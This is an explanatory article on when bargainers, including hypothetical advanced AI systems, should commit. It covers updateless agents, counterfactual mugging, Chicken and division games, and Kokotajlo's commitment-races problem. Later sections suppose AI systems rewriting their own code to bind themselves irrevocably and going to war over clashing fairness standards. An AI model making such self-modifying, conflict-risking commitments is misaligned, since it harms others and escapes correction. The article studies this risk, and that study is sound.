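# Committing Early or Late in Bargaining: Updateless Agents and Commitment Races

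## What it means to commit before or after learning

Decision theory and game theory both study when a party to a bargain should commit to how it will behave, given that it learns more about the other side the longer it waits. A union, for example, can fix its wage demand before or after it hears the company's offer. Waiting lets the union adapt its demand to what it learns, but a company that expects this has a reason to offer little. Much of the recent work on the problem comes from AI safety researchers, who ask how two capable AI systems would bargain if each could predict much of what the other will do. The problem also arises between people, however, and most of the concepts come from the general theory of choice.

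### Actions, policies and priors

An action is a single thing an agent does, such as accepting an offer. A policy assigns an action to each situation the agent might observe. For example, a policy might be to accept any offer above 40 and refuse the rest. Many of the situations a policy covers will never arise, but what the agent would do in them can still matter, because another party may act on a guess about it.

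To compare policies an agent needs a prior, meaning the probabilities from which it evaluates them. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), study how advanced AI systems might avoid disastrous commitments, and they write the value of a policy σ as

U(σ) = Σ p(σ → o) u(o).

The sum is over the possible outcomes o. The utility u(o) is a number for how good o is for the agent, and p(σ → o) is the probability, under the prior, that o comes about if the agent follows σ. The best policy has the largest sum. Decision theorists disagree about how to read the arrow. Some read p(σ → o) as an ordinary conditional probability, the probability of o given that the agent follows σ. Others read it as the probability of o when an intervention sets the agent's policy to σ. The formula works with either reading.

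In the usual theory of rational choice, an agent revises its probabilities as evidence comes in, then picks the action that is best by the revised probabilities. The standard rule for revising them is conditionalisation. When the agent becomes certain of a proposition, it sets each new degree of belief equal to its old degree of belief given that proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* connects this rule with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that an agent who maximises expected utility and learns by conditionalisation will always seek free evidence that may bear on its decision. For example, someone who wins $10 for correctly naming the upper face of a hidden coin can expect $5 without looking and $10 after looking, so looking is worth $5. An agent of this kind, who chooses each action using beliefs updated on everything it has learned, is an updateful agent.

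A problem arises when someone else rewards or punishes the agent for how it would respond to evidence. The standard illustration is what decision theorists call counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask you for $100 and give you nothing in return. On tails, they pay you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying is therefore the better policy ex ante, meaning judged before anyone knows how the coin lands. If it lands heads, paying is a loss of $100 ex post, meaning judged with that fact known. An updateful agent therefore refuses, so it would have received nothing on tails either. An updateless agent pays because it keeps to the policy that was best by a fixed prior, whatever it later observes, and that prior still gives tails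 a probability of one half.

An updateless agent should evaluate whole policies. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, at first had the agent use its prior to choose each action separately, then noticed that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent sees how a coin landed and asks for either $10 or $20, but gets nothing if its request differs from the one it would have made had the coin landed the other way. If it considers each side separately, it may ask for $10 simply because it expects that it would have asked for $10 on the other side. Comparing complete policies removes the problem, since "ask for $20 either way" beats every alternative. *Open-minded updatelessness* distinguishes updateless decision theory, in a footnote, from updatelessness itself, which it treats as a mode of planning that several theories can share.

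### An updateless agent still learns

Despite its name, an updateless agent still learns from what it observes. When the coin lands heads, it believes that the coin landed heads as firmly as anyone does. But the probabilities it uses to judge its policies stay fixed.

A policy can make actions depend on observations as closely as the agent likes. If a red light means that the red button pays and a blue light means that the blue button pays, the best policy under almost any prior is to press the button that matches the light. An updateful agent does the same, and the two kinds of agent behave alike in most ordinary decisions. They behave differently when the result in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another, as the $1,000 on tails depends on what it would do on heads. In such cases the updateless agent decides in advance how much its action will depend on what it learns,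 and it may decide not to let its action depend on that at all.

An updateless agent doesn't need to avoid learning what its opponent demands. It can hear the demand, believe it, and still act as it would have without hearing it, if that was the best policy according to its prior. But this makes the agent depend on its prior. It can plan to be flexible about anything the prior covers, but it cannot later reconsider whether it chose the right things to be flexible about. If the prior was poor, the agent keeps to a poor plan even when it can see that the plan is poor.

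### Pledges, sophistication and resolve

Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens but expected their song to lure him into danger, so he had his companions tie him to the mast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the story as an extreme case of a familiar strategy. A milder case is a savings scheme that takes part of a worker's pay each month and charges a significant penalty for withdrawals. External pledges like these work by removing a later option or penalizing it.

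On heads, the updateless agent pays its $100 because it follows the policy that was best by its prior. Nothing physically stops it from keeping the money, and nobody will fine it for doing so. It doesn't need to have promised to pay, and it will choose the same way even if it first hears of the game after the coin has landed.

Pledges and updatelessness both influence another party only to the extent that the party can foresee the behaviour. The foresight can be quite rough. Suppose the person with the coin judges correctly with probability q whether an agent is a payer or a refuser. Being a payer is then worth 500q − 50 dollars and being a refuser is worth 500 − 500q dollars, so paying is the better policy when q exceeds 0.55. An updateless agent that knows q is below 0.55 will refuse too.

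Philosophers have older terms for how an agent handles the gap between making a plan and carrying it out. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will prefer later and adopts only plans that it expects to follow. Before the coin toss, it predicts that it would refuse on heads, so it doesn't count on the $1,000, though it would sign a binding pledge if someone offered one. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and sticks to it, even when a fresh look at its options would favour something else.

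Philosophers disagree about whether resoluteness is rational. The usual test is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. The money arrives before the time for drinking, so by the afternoon you gain nothing by drinking. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that you should drink, because being rational means following the way of deliberating that serves you best overall, and people who deliberate resolutely get the million. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no widespread agreement on this, and some readers count the conclusion that you should drink as a mark against the theory. Defenders of sophisticated choice add that such a resolution is not feasible, because an agent who makes it will still choose afresh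 when the moment comes.

An updateless agent closely resembles a resolute one, but a resolute agent follows a plan it actually adopted, while an updateless agent follows the plan its prior would have favoured, even if it never made a plan. The feasibility objection has less force for a machine, since a programmer could design the machine to evaluate its choices by a fixed prior, though whether that would be wise is a separate question.

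### Two games

Two simple games are enough to state most of the arguments about timing. In Chicken, two players drive toward each other, and each can dare (drive on) or yield (swerve). Each wants the other to yield, but if neither does, they crash, which is the worst result for both. The payoffs here follow Macé and colleagues. A player gets 0 for winning (daring while the other yields), −1 for yielding while the other dares, and −10 for a crash. If both yield, each gets −ε, where ε is between 0 and 1, which is worse than winning but better than yielding alone. In the table, Alice's payoff comes first and her opponent's second.

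| | Opponent yields | Opponent dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice yields | −ε, −ε | −1, 0 |
| Alice dares | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

A best response is the action or policy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the other party. In Chicken, the best response to daring is to yield, since −1 beats −10, and the best response to yielding is to dare, since 0 beats −ε. Each player therefore wants to do the opposite of what the other does, and each prefers to be the one who dares.

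In the second game, two parties each demand a share of 100 units. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. The best response to any demand below 100 is to ask for exactly what remains, so the best response to a demand of 90 is 10. Any two demands that sum to exactly 100 are best responses to each other, so the rules alone give the parties no reason to choose an even split over a lopsided one.

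Chicken and the division game differ in how much the players lose when neither yields. In Chicken, a crash leaves each player 9 units worse off than yielding would have. In the division game, the loss depends on the share a party could have had. If one party demands 90 and the other insists on half, the second loses the 10 units it would have received by accepting, and the first loses 90. The division game also allows compromise and disagreement about which compromise is fair, neither of which can be represented with Chicken's two actions.

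### Early and late

Macé and colleagues describe a version of Chicken that separates two senses of going first. Alice's opponent is a predictor, and she sees its move before making her own. Her policy therefore specifies what she does if the predictor yields and what she does if it dares, which gives her four possible policies. The predictor moves first in time, but its move is a best response to Alice's policy, which it foresees perfectly. It dares if her policy is to yield to a dare, and it yields if her policy is to dare back.

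For this reason, "time 0" names a state of knowledge, the one from which the agent decides to go updateless. "Early" and "late" also refer to what the agent knows. A bargainer is early if it fixes its prior before learning things that bear on the bargain, such as the opponent's position, and late if it does so afterwards.

Suppose the other party in the division game has sent its demand in a sealed letter. A bargainer who chooses a policy on Friday without having opened the letter is early, while one who opened it on Monday, read a demand for 70 and chose a policy immediately is late, even though it acted four days sooner. The late bargainer takes the 70 as given, and if the demand is final, its best policy is to ask for 30. A bargainer can read the letter and still be early, as long as it keeps judging its policies by the probabilities it held before opening the letter.

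A late updateless bargainer still differs from an updateful one, which has no fixed prior. Faced with the demand for 70, both ask for 30. If the opponent then announces that it has bound itself to accept nothing less than 80, the updateful bargainer lowers its demand to 20. The late updateless bargainer does the same only if doing so was part of the best policy according to the prior it fixed on Monday.

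"Early" and "late" are also relative to particular facts. The same bargainer can commit early with respect to the opponent's demand and late with respect to how badly the opponent needs a deal. Between an agent that updates on nothing and one that updates on everything, there are many partly updateless agents. They can't all be ranked on a single scale, because one may update only on the opponent's demand and another only on the opponent's need for a deal. A bargainer can also learn by thought alone, for example by working out what its opponent will probably demand.

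A bargainer that commits to a policy when it knows little can influence an opponent who foresees that policy, but it may be wrong about the opponent. If it learns more first, it will understand the opponent better, but by then the opponent may have chosen its own position, expecting the bargainer to adapt. This raises the question of which state of knowledge a bargainer should base its policy on.

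## What early commitment gains and late commitment loses

In the version of Chicken where Alice faces a predictor, each of her four policies leads to a different best response or payoff, as the table shows.

| Alice's policy | Predictor's best response | Alice gets | Predictor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield whatever it does | Dare | −1 | 0 |
| Dare if it yields, yield if it dares | Dare | −1 | 0 |
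| Yield if it yields, dare if it dares | Yield | −ε | −ε |
| Dare whatever it does | Yield | 0 | −1 |

The predictor yields only if Alice would dare back, so her best policy is to dare whatever it does. She never crashes against this opponent, because it always yields to that policy.

Suppose instead that Alice goes updateless only after she has seen the predictor dare. The prior she fixes then gives probability 1 to the predictor having dared. Under that prior, daring back is worth −10 and yielding −1, so her best policy is to yield. A firm policy would have helped her only in the case where the predictor yields, which her prior now rules out. The predictor foresees this before it moves, so it dares. By fixing her prior late, Alice gets −1 when she could have had 0.

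Once Alice sees the dare, yielding is her best option, and she loses because the predictor could count on her to take it. The predictor gains the unit she loses, so the two payoffs add up to −1 either way, and early commitment only changes who yields. Early commitment can shift more in the division game. Suppose shares come in whole units. If the predictor foresees that Alice will demand 99 whatever it does, its best response is to demand 1. If it foresees that she will look at its demand and ask for what remains, it demands 99 itself.

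This is consistent with Good's theorem, by which an agent always has reason to look at free evidence, because the theorem is about an agent choosing alone, whose evidence doesn't depend on how it will respond. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from economics in which free information hurts the firm that gets it. Two firms make the same product at the same cost. If they choose their output simultaneously, they earn equal profits. If one firm (the follower) sees the other's output before choosing its own, the other firm (the leader) produces more, and the follower has to produce less and earns less. For illustration, suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. Choosing simultaneously, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16. If the follower looks first, the leader makes 6 units and earns 18,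 while the follower's best response is to make 3 units, which earns it 9.

The follower would like to ignore the leader's output and produce 4 units. Bertschinger and colleagues point out that it cannot credibly do this, because once it sees the leader produce 6 units, it does best by producing 3. An updateless follower could do it if it judged its policies by its prior from before it saw the leader's output, and if the leader foresaw this. The leader would then do best by producing 4 units too. The follower could even stick to 6 units, to which the leader's best response is 3, and so earn the profit the leader would otherwise have made, despite moving second.

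### An opponent who never yields

So far Alice has known that her opponent responds to her policy. *Open-minded updatelessness* adds a type of opponent that dares whatever her policy is. Macé and colleagues call this type "crazy", but "stubborn" is a better word, because some of these opponents are sane. One might be a predictor that dares by mistake, or because it wrongly predicted that Alice would yield. In real bargaining, a stubborn opponent is more likely to be one that has committed to a demand based on an idea of fairness that Alice never considered.

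Let p be the prior probability that the opponent is stubborn, and suppose that Alice sees its move but not its type. If her policy is to always dare, she gets 0 against an ordinary opponent, which yields, and −10 against a stubborn one, which dares, so she gets −10p on average. If her policy is to yield to a dare, ordinary opponents dare because they expect her to yield, and stubborn opponents dare anyway, so she always gets −1. Always daring is better only if p is below 1/10.

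The threshold is the loss from yielding divided by the loss from a crash. If the loss from a crash were 1,000 instead of 10, Alice should stand firm only if she thought that fewer than one opponent in a thousand was stubborn. She therefore has to be surer that the other side will respond to her when the conflict would be more destructive.

### Three moments of commitment

We can use the same payoffs to compare three moments at which Alice might fix her prior. This comparison is calculated from the published model; Macé and colleagues don't make it.

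If Alice commits before she learns anything, she gets the larger of −10p and −1. If she learns the opponent's type before the opponent has settled on its move, she yields to a stubborn opponent and gets −1. Against an ordinary opponent she commits to daring, and the opponent foresees this and yields, so she gets 0. Her average is −p. If she waits until the opponent has moved, an ordinary opponent foresees that she will yield to a dare, so both types dare and she gets −1.

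| When Alice fixes her prior | Value to Alice | If p = 0.05 | If p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning anything | The larger of −10p and −1 | −0.5 (stands firm) | −1 (yields) |
| After learning the type, before the move is settled | −p | −0.05 | −0.3 |
| After seeing the move | −1 | −1 | −1 |

When 5% of opponents are stubborn (p = 0.05), Alice gains 0.45 by learning her opponent's type before she commits, because she no longer crashes into the stubborn ones. If she also waits to see the opponent's move, she loses 0.95, because ordinary opponents now dare too. At p = 0.3, Alice would yield to everyone if she committed before learning anything. Learning the type gains her 0.7, because she can stand firm against the 70% of opponents who are ordinary. If she also waits for the move, she yields to everyone again and loses the whole 0.7, so committing first is no better for her than committing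 last.

Knowing the opponent's type helps Alice because the type doesn't depend on how she would respond to learning it, whereas an ordinary opponent's move does depend on how she would respond to it. She gains the most from knowing the type, 0.9, at the threshold of 1/10. Below the threshold she has fewer crashes to avoid, and above it there are fewer ordinary opponents to stand firm against.

Alice can commit early and still benefit from learning her opponent's type. If she expects to find it out in time, she can adopt from the start a policy of daring against ordinary opponents and yielding to stubborn ones, which is also worth −p. The first row of the table is for the case where she never finds out. The important choice is therefore which facts she lets her action depend on. Martín Soto describes the general choice similarly in the discussion under the post *Updatelessness doesn't solve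 most problems*: if an agent lets its action depend on more information, it can respond correctly in some situations, but other agents can exploit it in others.

### Passing for stubborn

Learning an opponent's type helps Alice only if ordinary opponents can't pass for stubborn ones. An ordinary opponent gets −1 if Alice recognises it and 0 if she takes it for stubborn, so it has a reason to pretend. If every ordinary opponent can pretend successfully, Alice learns nothing by looking. She then faces the same choice as before, getting −1 if she yields and −10p if she stands firm.

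The test can fail to help Alice even if ordinary opponents only sometimes pass for stubborn. Suppose an ordinary opponent passes with probability m, and Alice yields only to opponents who look stubborn. Her average payoff is then −p − (1 − p)m. At p = 0.05, this is worse than standing firm against everyone if m is above about 0.47. At p = 0.3, she would otherwise yield to everyone, so even a poor test helps her.

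*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models this kind of pretence between two parties dividing a surplus. Each party has some probability of being an obstinate type that always demands the same share and refuses anything less. A rational party starts by choosing an obstinate type to imitate, and then both sides hold out until one concedes. Because only rational parties ever concede, each party looks more likely to be obstinate the longer it holds out, so even a slight initial suspicion can grow into certainty. But imitating a greedier type weakens a party's position, because its opponent has less to gain by conceding and is therefore willing to wait longer.

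Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model in laboratory experiments and found that people did imitate the obstinate types. Holding out is therefore weak evidence that an opponent is really stubborn. Alice would do better to rely on evidence that an ordinary opponent could not have arranged, such as a record of how it behaved before it had any reason to impress her.

### Schelling on binding oneself

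Long before anyone wrote about updateless agents, the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. Because $16,000 is now his real limit, the seller can either accept it or lose the sale.

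Schelling noticed that the seller can get the buyer released from the bet by offering the third party a modest sum, since the third party collects nothing if the sale falls through. An updateless buyer would commit without a bet, so the seller would have no third party to approach. But without a recorded bet to show, the buyer would have to convince the seller in some other way that he would refuse a higher price.

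Schelling also imagined a society where everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If each side knows the worst terms the other would accept, the first firm offer ends the bargaining, because the other side can only take it or leave it. He compared this with the legal doctrine of the last clear chance, which covers accidents that one party could still prevent after the other no longer could. A bargainer who commits leaves the last clear chance to the opponent. For example, if one driver speeds up until he can't stop, a second driver who realises this has to give way.

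Real commitments are usually harder to make. Schelling described union officials who persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less than $2 an hour. Management might have hoped to settle for $1.60, but the negotiators would now lose their positions if they agreed to it. Neither the officials nor management can be sure how firmly this tactic binds the officials. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves.

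### The pressure to commit too soon

Schelling focused mostly on what a bargainer can gain by committing. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, asked what happens when every party understands the gain and can commit easily. The argument is about what Kokotajlo calls "consequentialists", agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care how its present options came about, even if someone else created them out of malice.

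Kokotajlo describes these agents as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, but they also give in to credible threats because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up. Concern for reputation usually restrains both tendencies. For example, a child may refuse to hand over lunch money because giving in once would invite more bullying. But when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters too little, an agent that commits first can largely control what a later one does. "First" again refers to knowledge rather than clock time, since each agent gives way to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses.

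From this, *The Commitment Races problem* concludes that agents will commit sooner than is good for them as a group. Waiting would let each agent learn more and commit more wisely, but committing early can influence others who are still learning. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. Both would gain if they kept passing for a while, but each wants to end the game just before the other does.

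Extending the Chicken calculation shows this pressure. At p = 0.05, Alice would like to learn the opponent's type before committing, since this would raise her payoff from −0.5 to −0.05. But suppose the opponent might settle on its move before she learns its type, in which case she gets −1. If she thinks the chance of this is above about 47%, she does better by committing at once to dare. An ordinary opponent yields and gets −1 whether she commits at once or learns its type in time. A stubborn opponent crashes into her if she commits at once, whereas she would have yielded if she had known its type. Being able to count on having time to learn would therefore leave Alice and a stubborn opponent better off than if she committed at once, and an ordinary opponent no worse off.

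Kokotajlo observes that going updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents that feel pressure to commit early have a reason to become updateless early, while their priors are still poor. Kokotajlo expects this pressure to be stronger among AI systems than among people. A person can't easily form a lifelong resolve at will, but an AI system that can alter its own code may be able to, and others may find its commitments easier to believe. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against. Kokotajlo presents this as a risk and is not certain that it is a big problem. Kokotajlo also recalls resolving to be updateless from then on after first learning about the idea, and later being glad that the resolution wasn't binding.

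*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that there is no real hurry, even for an artificial superintelligence (ASI). On this view, an agent's main deadline is the moment it reads the other side's commitment, and it can put off reading for as long as it likes while it thinks. If this is right, Alice can always learn enough to avoid a foolish commitment, provided she doesn't look at her opponent's commitment.

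Updates to the post identify two difficulties. First, an agent deciding what to commit to may find it hard not to imagine its opponent, and if it imagines the opponent accurately, it has in effect read the opponent's commitment. Second, an agent seems to gain by making an exception for stubborn opponents who committed without foreseeing that it would do so. Yielding to them avoids a clash, and it can't have encouraged them to commit. But if agents make this exception, an opponent can again win by binding itself early and without much thought. The objection therefore weakens the idea that agents must race to commit at the earliest time, but an agent may still gain some advantage by committing before it thinks about how others will respond.

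### What the advantage requires

A commitment can influence the other party only if that party observes or predicts it. Schelling called an unseen commitment a needless surrender of flexibility. In Chicken, the prediction also has to be quite accurate for standing firm to be the better policy. Suppose there are no stubborn opponents, and the opponent predicts Alice's policy correctly with probability q and responds to that prediction. Standing firm is then worth −10(1 − q) to her. Yielding to a dare is worth −q, because an opponent that wrongly expects her to stand firm will yield to her. Standing firm is better only if q is above 10/11, or about 91%.

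A result from economics suggests that even slight inaccuracy could remove the advantage of committing early. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the first mover's advantage disappears if the second mover observes the first move with even a little noise. *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring* (2023) explains that the second mover stops trusting the signal. In the example of the two firms, a follower who is already sure the leader will make 4 units treats a signal of 6 as an error and makes 4 as well. The leader then can't gain by making 6, so both firms make 4, as they would if they chose simultaneously.

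Later work limits this result. van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that the result depends on ruling out equilibria in which players randomise. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a randomised equilibrium close to the one with the full first-mover advantage. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) finds that the advantage also survives small enough noise in a two-firm market where a signal can arise only from outputs within a limited range. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports a laboratory experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a different signal quality. Experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted.

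The second mover also needs a reason to check what the leader has done. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) showed that in many standard games, if observing the leader's move even slightly reduces the second mover's payoff, the players' payoffs return to what they would be if nobody could observe the move. Together, these results suggest that an imperfectly visible commitment can still work, but that its success depends heavily on what the other party already believes. In Chicken, an opponent who is convinced that Alice will yield may dismiss signs of her firmness as errors or not bother to check.

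An opponent may also gain by making itself impossible to reach. As Schelling observed, a racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home. This works only if the other side knows, before it commits, that the opponent is unreachable. Someone who leaves town after the threat is sent doesn't prevent it and still suffers the consequences.

The commitment also works only if the other party yields once it knows of it. Schelling allowed that the bet might make the seller of the house so angry that he would refuse, out of spite, to sell. A spiteful opponent has the same effect as a stubborn one on a bargainer who has already committed, so the chance of meeting either counts toward p.

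Finally, the other party must not already be bound. In a footnote, Schelling imagines that the first driver to become fully and visibly insured against accidents wins the right of way, because he no longer has a reason to avoid a crash. The other driver can't copy him, since no company will insure a second driver against meeting the first. Usually, though, both sides can commit, and Schelling pointed out that a threat can't deter someone who has already committed to the act it was meant to prevent. If Alice binds herself to dare without knowing that her opponent has already done the same, they crash. That risk is a reason to hold back. With these payoffs, committing to dare is no longer worthwhile for her once she thinks that more than one opponent in ten is already bound.

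## How commitments made in ignorance collide

So far only Alice has chosen when to commit, while her opponent either responded to her policy or was stubborn from the start. Now suppose her opponent, Bob, is an updateless agent with the same payoffs and the same chance to commit early. Even if each follows the policy that is best by their own prior, they can reach the worst outcome in the game.

### Chicken with two early commitments

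Alice thinks there is a 5% chance that Bob has already bound himself to dare. If he hasn't, she expects him to foresee her policy and respond to it. As in the earlier calculation at p = 0.05, committing to dare is worth −0.5 to her and yielding is worth −1, so she commits. Bob knows as little about Alice as she does about him and makes the same calculation, so he commits too, and they crash and get −10 each.

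Alice and Bob both did the arithmetic correctly, but they started from a bad estimate, a 5% chance that the other would commit. Anyone with Bob's prior commits, so if everyone Alice might meet has that prior, the true chance is 100%. More pessimism doesn't solve the problem in general. If both had put the chance above 10%, both would have held back, and then either one could have won by committing.

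DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that two updateless agents are in effect playing simultaneous Chicken. Each refuses to let its action depend on knowing the other's demand, because that knowledge would weaken its position. Daring is then better than yielding only if the other player is unlikely to dare. If ε, the small loss when both yield, is 0.5 and Bob dares with probability r, daring is worth −10r to Alice and yielding is worth −r − 0.5(1 − r), so daring is better only if r is below 1/19, or about 5.3%.

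If Alice and Bob each dared one time in nineteen, and each knew this about the other, neither could do better by changing. They would crash in one meeting out of 361. Crashes are therefore rare when players' beliefs about each other are accurate in this way, but certain when each player puts the chance that the other will dare at 5% and so dares. DiGiovanni points out that two agents won't necessarily compute their policies from identical priors. Even identical priors may not help, since Alice and Bob can both be wrong about each other in the same way.

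DiGiovanni accepts that updatelessness might prevent a more foolish kind of commitment, in which an agent ignores information it could have used without weakening its position. For example, an agent might insist on its own idea of a fair split only because it never thought of another. But the collision in Chicken involves no such oversight, because Alice commits knowing that Bob may be bound and having assigned a probability to it.

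### Demands for more than half

Suppose Alice and Bob each choose a demand in the division game without knowing the other's. Each believes that the other will demand 40 with probability 0.85 and 50 with probability 0.15. A demand for 50 is compatible with both, so each expects it to yield 50 for certain. A demand for 60 succeeds only if the other demands 40, so its expected value is 0.85 × 60 = 51, which is 1 more. Both therefore demand 60, and because the demands add up to 120, both get nothing.

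Neither prior gives any probability to a demand for 60, which is what the other party actually makes. But just giving that demand some probability isn't enough. The table shows what each demand is worth under three sets of beliefs.

| Probability that the other party demands 40, 50, 60 | Value of demanding 40 | Value of demanding 50 | Value of demanding 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.15, 0 | 40 | 50 | 51 |
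| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 40 | 47.5 | 48 |
| 0.667, 0.133, 0.2 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If each party sees a 5% chance that the other will demand 60, demanding 60 is still the best policy, so two parties with these beliefs collide as before. With the probabilities in the last row, the three demands are equally good. If both parties choose among them with exactly those probabilities, each is right about the other and neither can gain by changing. Even then, their demands are incompatible about 9% of the time, and each expects 40 units, when an even split would give each 50. The economist Vincent Crawford notes in his lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* (2013) that games of this kind have a continuum of such wasteful equilibria, alongside all the efficient ones.

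Schelling described the same danger in a variation on his "cross my heart" society, in which the parties must bargain by letter and the oath takes effect on signing. A buyer may bind himself to pay no more than $16,000 for a house while the seller's letter, binding her to accept no less than $19,000, is already in the post. The sale then fails, even though the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. Anyone about to sign has to consider how likely the other party is to have signed already or to sign before the letter arrives.

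Schelling also saw that a single commitment can cause a breakdown, because a party that doesn't know the other's limit may bind itself to a demand the other cannot meet. If a union stakes its leaders' positions on winning $2 an hour and the company can't afford $2, there will be a strike, however flexible the company is.

### Reasoning as if one chose first

Philosophers noticed the collision in Chicken while arguing about the foundations of game theory. Edward McClennen, a defender of resolute choice, had criticised a standard assumption, that rational players expect their opponents to foresee what they will do. He held that it would justify a ridiculous rule, under which each player acts as though they choose first and their opponent then responds. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, agrees that the rule is ridiculous, since two drivers in Chicken who both follow it will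 die in a head-on crash, but he denies that the assumption leads to the rule.

Gibbard's argument depends on two ways of reading an "if". He imagines that he has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice test. He is slow at arithmetic but always right in the end. Before doing the sum, he can reasonably think, "If I am going to mark $130, then $130 is the right answer." But it would be foolish to mark $130 just because it is more than $125. If he were to mark $130, the total would still be $125, and he would get nothing.

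A driver in Chicken can make the same mistake. She may reasonably think, "If I am going to drive straight, my opponent expects it," because she trusts him to work out what it is rational for her to do. It doesn't follow that if she were to drive straight, he would have expected it and would swerve. She needs this second claim to justify driving straight, and she can't assume it while she is still working out what is rational.

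Under the faulty rule, she compares how well daring does against the best response to daring (0) with how well yielding does against the best response to yielding (−1), and daring always comes out ahead. A strategy passes the sound test if, with the opponent's best response to it held fixed, it does at least as well as the alternatives. Daring and yielding both pass, because each is the best response to the other. The sound test therefore doesn't recommend a crash, but it also doesn't determine what either driver should do.

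The second claim was true when Alice faced a perfect predictor. If she were to dare, the predictor would foresee this and yield, so she was right to choose as though she went first. The claim is false against Bob, because he fixed his policy without letting it depend on hers. Gibbard and McClennen reject the reasoning that won her the game against the predictor. Her payoff from using it varies with whether her opponent's policy depends on hers, which she may not know.

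Agents that can read each other's programs can't always predict each other. Gibbard illustrates this with *ampeh*, a game that girls play in Ghana, in which two players jump and land on one foot. One tries to land on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid a match. If two robots played it and each could read the other's whole program, at least one would be too slow to work out what the other will do. If both could do so in time, one would always match and the other would always avoid matching, which is impossible.

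### Conflict that is worth risking

A conflict leaves both parties worse off than some agreement they could have made. Scholars of war find it puzzling that wars happen at all, since both sides could have kept what the fighting destroys. DiGiovanni argues that people who conclude from this that very capable AI systems would never fight each other are confusing ex post with ex ante optimality. Once Alice and Bob have both demanded 60, each wishes that they had agreed on an even split, so the clash is a mistake ex post. But each chose the best policy ex ante, given what they believed at the time.

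An aggressive agent can gamble on others giving way without being nearly certain that they will. If a party is sure of getting 50 by asking for 50, asking for 60 is better only if it has more than a 50/60 chance of success, or about 83%. The required chance is lower for a greedier demand. Asking for 90 is better than a sure 50 if the other party is more than about 56% likely to settle for 10.

The agent's attitude to risk also matters. Suppose its utility is the square root of its share, so that it cares more about avoiding a total loss than about gaining a few extra units. It should ask for 60 only if the chance of success is above 91%, and with the beliefs in the example it would ask for 50. DiGiovanni expects that hawkish demands won't be the norm, since more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. He also expects capable agents to generally avoid catastrophic conflict.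 He claims only that agents with unusual enough preferences or priors can find the risk worth taking, and that nobody can be confident that every powerful AI system will lack such preferences or priors.

DiGiovanni distinguishes two sources of the uncertainty. One is private information: a party may know how strong it is but be unable to prove it. The other is commitment made before the parties know each other's commitments. Removing the first source doesn't remove the second. For example, suppose two parties could fight over 100 units, both know that the first would win with probability 0.6, and each would lose the equivalent of 20 units by fighting. Fighting is then worth an average of 40 units to the first party and 20 to the second. They could instead hold a "mock fight", dividing the units in proportion to their chances of winning, which would give them 60 and 40.

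Both prefer the mock fight to a real one, but the same is true of any other split that gives the first party between 40 and 80. The first could insist on 75, pointing out that the second would still be better off than if they fought, and the second could insist on 55 for the same reason. If they have bound themselves to these demands, which total 130, they fight, even though each always knew the other's strength. Making the fight more damaging widens the range of splits that both prefer to it, which gives them more to disagree about.

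Agreeing to avoid waste doesn't settle the bargain. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other outcome would make one party better off without making the other worse off. In the division game, every split that uses all 100 units is efficient, including 99 for one party and 1 for the other.

DiGiovanni contrasts bargaining with collective action, where the parties agree on the outcome they want but have trouble reaching it. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The players can solve this problem if each can bind itself to cooperate provided that the other does too. In Chicken, a conditional promise to "choose the efficient outcome" wouldn't help, because Alice and Bob each have a different one in mind.

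### Fair-minded parties with different standards

Demands can collide even when neither party is greedy. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that each modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution allows. Many years later they meet, discover the difference, and are bound by their commitments to fight an all-out war.

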